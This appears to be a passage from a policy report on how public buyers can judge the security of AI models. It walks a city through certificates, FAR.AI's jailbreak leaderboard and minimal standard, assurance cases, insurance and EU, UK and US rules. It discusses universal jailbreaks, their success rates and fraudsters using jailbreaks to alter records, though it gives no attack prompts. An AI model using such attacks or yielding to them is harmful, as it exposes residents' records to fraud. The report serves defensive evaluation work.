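ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. According to UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, it covers leadership, risk management, operational controls, performance evaluation and continual improvement. A certificate means an outside auditor found that the organisation's management system met the standard. It supports a statement such as "this supplier has a process for finding and treating AI risks". It doesn't show that the process found a particular weakness, and the auditor need not have tested the product by attacking it.

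UKAS checks and accredits the companies that issue certificates, which confirms their "competence, impartiality and consistent approach". BSI (2025) announced in November 2025 that it was the first to qualify for ISO/IEC 42001. PECB (2026) announced the first UKAS accreditation for certifying individual AI auditors in August 2026. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the companies that certify. *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems*, from the accountancy body ICAEW, points out that one person rarely has all the skills these audits need. These checks make a careless audit less likely, but none measures how often attacks on a product succeed.

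If both of the city's suppliers had certificates, the city still wouldn't know which assistant was safer. If only Supplier A had one, the city might reasonably expect A to fix flaws faster. Marsh McLennan found that companies which install security updates quickly have fewer incidents, which suggests that good management matters, though that study didn't cover ISO/IEC 42001. The city should also read the certificate's scope, because a supplier can certify only part of its business.

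### A floor for products

FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside its leaderboard. Timm and colleagues define meeting the standard as having "reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards", so that no known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks reliably gets dangerous help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The standard is based on defences that several developers already use, so people can apply it without first agreeing on how much risk is acceptable.

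Failing the standard is much more informative than passing it. A universal jailbreak has to succeed on more than three quarters of the requests in a domain, and FAR.AI's judge raises too few false alarms for one to be recorded by mistake. But a model could pass even if a jailbreak worked on 70% of the requests, and the first version of the standard does not cover attacks that adapt to the target.

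*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments require the standard in public purchasing. The best argument for this is that attackers refused by one model can try another, so the weakest widely available model puts everyone at risk. If public buyers refuse to pay for that model, its developer has a reason to improve it. The test may not need to be expensive either, because random combinations exposed the same weak points as expert-chosen ones in the two models that failed, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across ten model-domain pairs.

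The standard is a weak filter for the city's purchase because it doesn't cover changes to residents' records. The city would need its own minimum standard, such as its board's limit on successful record-changing attacks. It should also count a pass only for the model version tested. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but the newer model had about as many or more in the other four domains.

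### A case for one use

An *assurance case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use and setting. Engineers have long written such cases for nuclear plants and railways. The AI Security Institute recommends that developers start evaluating safeguards against misuse in a similar way, by stating what the safeguards have to achieve.

The setting matters because suppliers sell one model in many forms. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends judging safeguards separately for each major form of deployment, since the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. In 2023, Trail of Bits' *We need a new way to measure AI security* proposed using the *operational design domain*, a term from self-driving cars for the conditions in which a system is meant to work.

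Suppose the city wants Supplier A's assistant to prepare changes to records, with a clerk approving each one. The main claim might be that fraud will cause no more than five false changes a year on average. Three further claims support it:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Every change goes through the clerk | Permission settings, and a test that tries to get around them | Another route to the records |
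| The clerk catches at least 92% of fraudulent changes | The clerk caught 285 of 300 planted ones (95%, with a margin of error of about 3 points) | Real frauds are harder to spot than planted ones |
| No more than 50 people a year try | Fraud reports from the old enquiry service | Someone publishes a working jailbreak |

Even if all 50 attackers got past the model, the clerk would miss at most 8% of their changes, or four a year. At $5,000 each, the missed changes would cost $20,000, well below the $100,000 that the assistant saves. This argument doesn't depend on the attack success rate, so the city doesn't need to know whether A's rate is 4% or 34%.

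But the argument is flawed because it assumes that fraudsters give up once the clerk catches them. If each fraudster could submit ten changes, and the clerk had an independent 8% chance of missing each one, 57% of the fraudsters would get at least one through, or about 28 people a year. Locking an account after the first rejected fraud would largely fix this, provided that fraudsters couldn't easily open new accounts. A council member could easily miss the problem, since every line of the table looks sensible.

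Experts can miss such problems too, especially if they expect to find that a system is safe. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and 14 people died. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, partly because the people involved had already assumed the aircraft was safe. A city that relies on an assurance case should therefore pay someone who didn't write it to look for flaws.

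### Contracts and insurance

A contract can require the supplier to pay for losses under stated conditions, and an insurance policy can require an insurer to do the same, but neither guarantees that attacks will be rare.

The limits of the promise matter as much as the price. Suppose Supplier A agrees to pay up to $50,000 a year to correct altered records. At $5,000 each, that covers ten records. If one attacker altered a hundred, the city would have to pay the other $450,000. Payment also can't undo a loss of privacy, such as the leak of a resident's address.

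An insurance quote can still help the city narrow its estimate of A's expected harm, which runs from $10,000 to $85,000 a year without the clerk. If an insurer offered full cover for $15,000, it would presumably expect to pay out less than that, which suggests the harm is near the lower end of the range. The city shouldn't rely heavily on this inference, because insurers lack good data on attacks on AI and may set a low price to win business. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), from the British technology trade association techUK, reports that insurers now consider assurance practices when deciding coverage, but gives no figures.

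The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company created AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, and also arranges insurance for them. The standard combines required controls with adversarial testing, so its certificate concerns the product more directly than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does. The company has a reason to be strict, because claims on badly tested agents would cost its insurance business money, but also a reason to be lenient, because more certificates bring in more customers. For Supplier A's assistant, the city would have to check that the tests covered changes to records and that the insurance policy covered the city's own losses.

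### What the rules require in December 2026

Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that decide who is eligible for public benefits. It probably wouldn't apply to an assistant that only answers enquiries. The text, in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout a system's life but sets no numerical minimum. Suppliers must declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use, and Article 13 requires the instructions to also cover tested levels of robustness and cybersecurity.

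The EU AI Act uses "robustness" differently from most research on attacks. In Article 15, the word mainly concerns errors, faults and inconsistencies, while resistance to poisoning and altered inputs comes under "cybersecurity". A supplier could therefore make a true statement about robustness under the Act that has nothing to do with attackers. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, examine the difficulties of applying these provisions and hope to bring the legal terms closer to machine learning research.

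Legislators have postponed Article 15 of the EU AI Act until 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses, such as hiring and benefits, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*).

European standards are meant to fill in the detail. If a company follows a standard that the European Commission has accepted and listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a *presumption of conformity*), according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The first AI Act standard to be listed was EN 18286 on quality management, in October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). It covers how a company manages its work, not how well a product resists attack.

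The standard on attacks is still a draft by two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. Its catalogue entry, *prEN 18282* (2026), gives 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date. The draft itself, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), lists measures to prevent, detect and respond to each kind of attack. It also includes requirements for adversarial testing, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, and events that trigger a new test. The draft is meant to provide "objective criteria" for judging whether a measure is adequate, but its clause on acceptance criteria is less than a page long, which leaves little room for separate limits for different systems. Suppliers may also use alternative measures if they can justify them, and the draft does not guarantee protection against all attacks.

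The standards bodies are working under time pressure. CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards could skip the final vote after a positive consultation, and that any comments would be left for the next version. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission to be more open about how the standards are made (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

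Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) lists ISO/IEC 24029, on the robustness of neural networks, among the published international standards. The standard's first part surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods, and its second explains how to use formal methods, which prove properties mathematically. The user chooses the robustness goal, so a supplier could follow the standard and prove robustness only to changes far smaller than a real attacker would make.

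In the United States, OMB's memorandum M-25-22, the purchasing companion to M-25-21, covers contract terms such as data rights and continued monitoring. Both memoranda bind federal agencies but not cities. In the UK, the Procurement Act 2023 requires public bodies to choose the "most advantageous" tender and has no special test for AI.

| Document | Who must follow it | Numerical limit on successful attacks |
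|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Suppliers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that seek a certificate | None |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | Anyone who adopts its methods | None |
| OMB memoranda | US federal agencies | None |
| UK Procurement Act | Most UK public bodies | None |
| FAR.AI's Minimal Standard | Nobody, unless a buyer requires it | FAR.AI's test looks for jailbreaks that succeed on more than 75% of requests in a domain |

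The laws understandably give no numbers, since what any percentage means depends on the attacks, the number of attempts, the judge and the use. But this leaves the city's board to set a limit itself.

### The UK's plan for better assessors

A board that can't judge a limit or an assurance case may hire an outside assessor. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) counted 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market in 2024, but DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) gives buyers reasons for caution:

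- *Quality.* Buyers can't easily tell which assessors are good. DSIT cites a report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.
- *Skills.* Assessors need to know about machine learning, law and governance, and firms struggle to find such people. Most train their own auditors.
- *Access to information.* Companies may refuse to share training data or details of a model because of commercial secrecy, or fear that sharing too much would weaken their security.

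Access determines what an assessor can conclude. Someone who sees only documents can check whether Supplier A has a testing policy, but can't find out whether the assistant resists an attack. A supplier that builds on another company's model may be unable to provide more access even if it is willing.

DSIT considered certifying assessment methods and accrediting firms, but judged the market too immature for either to reach its potential. It warned that certifying methods now might suggest a consensus that doesn't exist. Certification can also be slow. Under the Common Criteria, an older scheme for security products, it takes six months to a year on average, by which time a supplier may have replaced its model. DSIT therefore chose to start with the people who do the assessments, through four actions:

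| Action planned in September 2025 | Progress by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Form a consortium to develop a profession | Launched in June 2026 for an initial year, and working on a voluntary code of ethics |
| Define the skills assessors need | Work under way, but no agreed framework by September |
| Map the information assessors need | Work under way |
| Open an £11 million innovation fund in spring 2026 | A September event was still to discuss its priorities "as it opens for applications" |

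BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists UKAS, BSI and the National Physical Laboratory among the consortium's members. The National Physical Laboratory has also launched a Centre for AI Measurement. techUK's *One year on* (2026) says the centre should help make assessors' claims comparable, but that the sector still has no professional body to uphold standards. Buckley (2026), in *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, describes delivery of the roadmap as "well underway", but this assessment is not independent because Buckley works for techUK, which is helping to deliver it.

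The roadmap doesn't cover certifying AI products, so even if it fully succeeded, the city would not get a grade for Supplier A's assistant. It also doesn't list assessors' financial independence among the main barriers. If suppliers choose and pay their own assessors, an assessor who reports bad news may lose the next contract. The city could avoid this by choosing the assessor itself and requiring the supplier to give that assessor access.

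Demand for AI assurance is growing faster than the profession that provides it. *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'* (O'Sullivan, 2026) quotes Emma Logan of BCS, the British institute for IT professionals, as saying that organisations are "becoming desperate for assurance" while the field is still emerging. Organisations in that position may accept whatever certificate is available.

### Government tests as a seal of approval

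The US government's voluntary tests of new models could become such a certificate. PYMNTS's *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* (August 2026) predicted that banks might soon treat them as "something closer to a seal of inspection". This is plausible, because regulated companies want evidence that they took care, and a government test is easy to cite. But PYMNTS published the prediction one day after the White House said it had finalised its plans, so it isn't evidence of what banks do.

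Under an executive order of June 2026, agencies use a classified benchmark to measure how capable a model is at cyber operations. If the model reaches a secret threshold, the government asks the developer for access for up to 30 days before the first release. The result doesn't show whether the model resists jailbreaks or prompt injection, so a bank's chatbot could be easy to manipulate whether or not its model reached the threshold.

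Outsiders also can't check the process. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the standards, because these centres don't depend on money from the developers. By August the White House had not published the metrics, and in November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. A buyer who hears that a model "went through government testing" should not rate the product as more resistant to attacks on that basis.

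### Comparison or fit

Supporters of scores can point out that only a shared test reveals how far one supplier lags behind another. FAR.AI says that before its leaderboard, developers usually compared each model's safeguards with those of their own previous model. Buyers could see a developer's progress, but they could not see that one company's model was over a hundred times cheaper to break than another's. Separate assurance cases, each written for one use, would probably not have revealed the difference. A buyer can also read a public ranking in a minute, and the ranking embarrasses the companies at the bottom. It is still unknown whether that embarrassment leads to better safeguards, because the leaderboard dates only from July 2026.

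The argument for assurance cases is that they address the decision the buyer has to make. Leaderboards don't cover the clerk, the locked accounts or the permission to change records, which affect the city's losses more than the choice of model does. But assurance cases take time and expertise to prepare, so a small town can't commission one for every chatbot. A long, confidently worded document may also give councillors as much false reassurance as a good grade.

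Suppliers and buyers can share some of the cost. Buckley recommends reusable evidence, which saves buyers from paying for the same work again. Supplier A could commission one independent test of its assistant that records the attacks, the attempts and the judge's errors, and give the results to every city. Each city would then only need to add claims about its own permissions, staff and records, which its officials can check without knowing how a jailbreak works.
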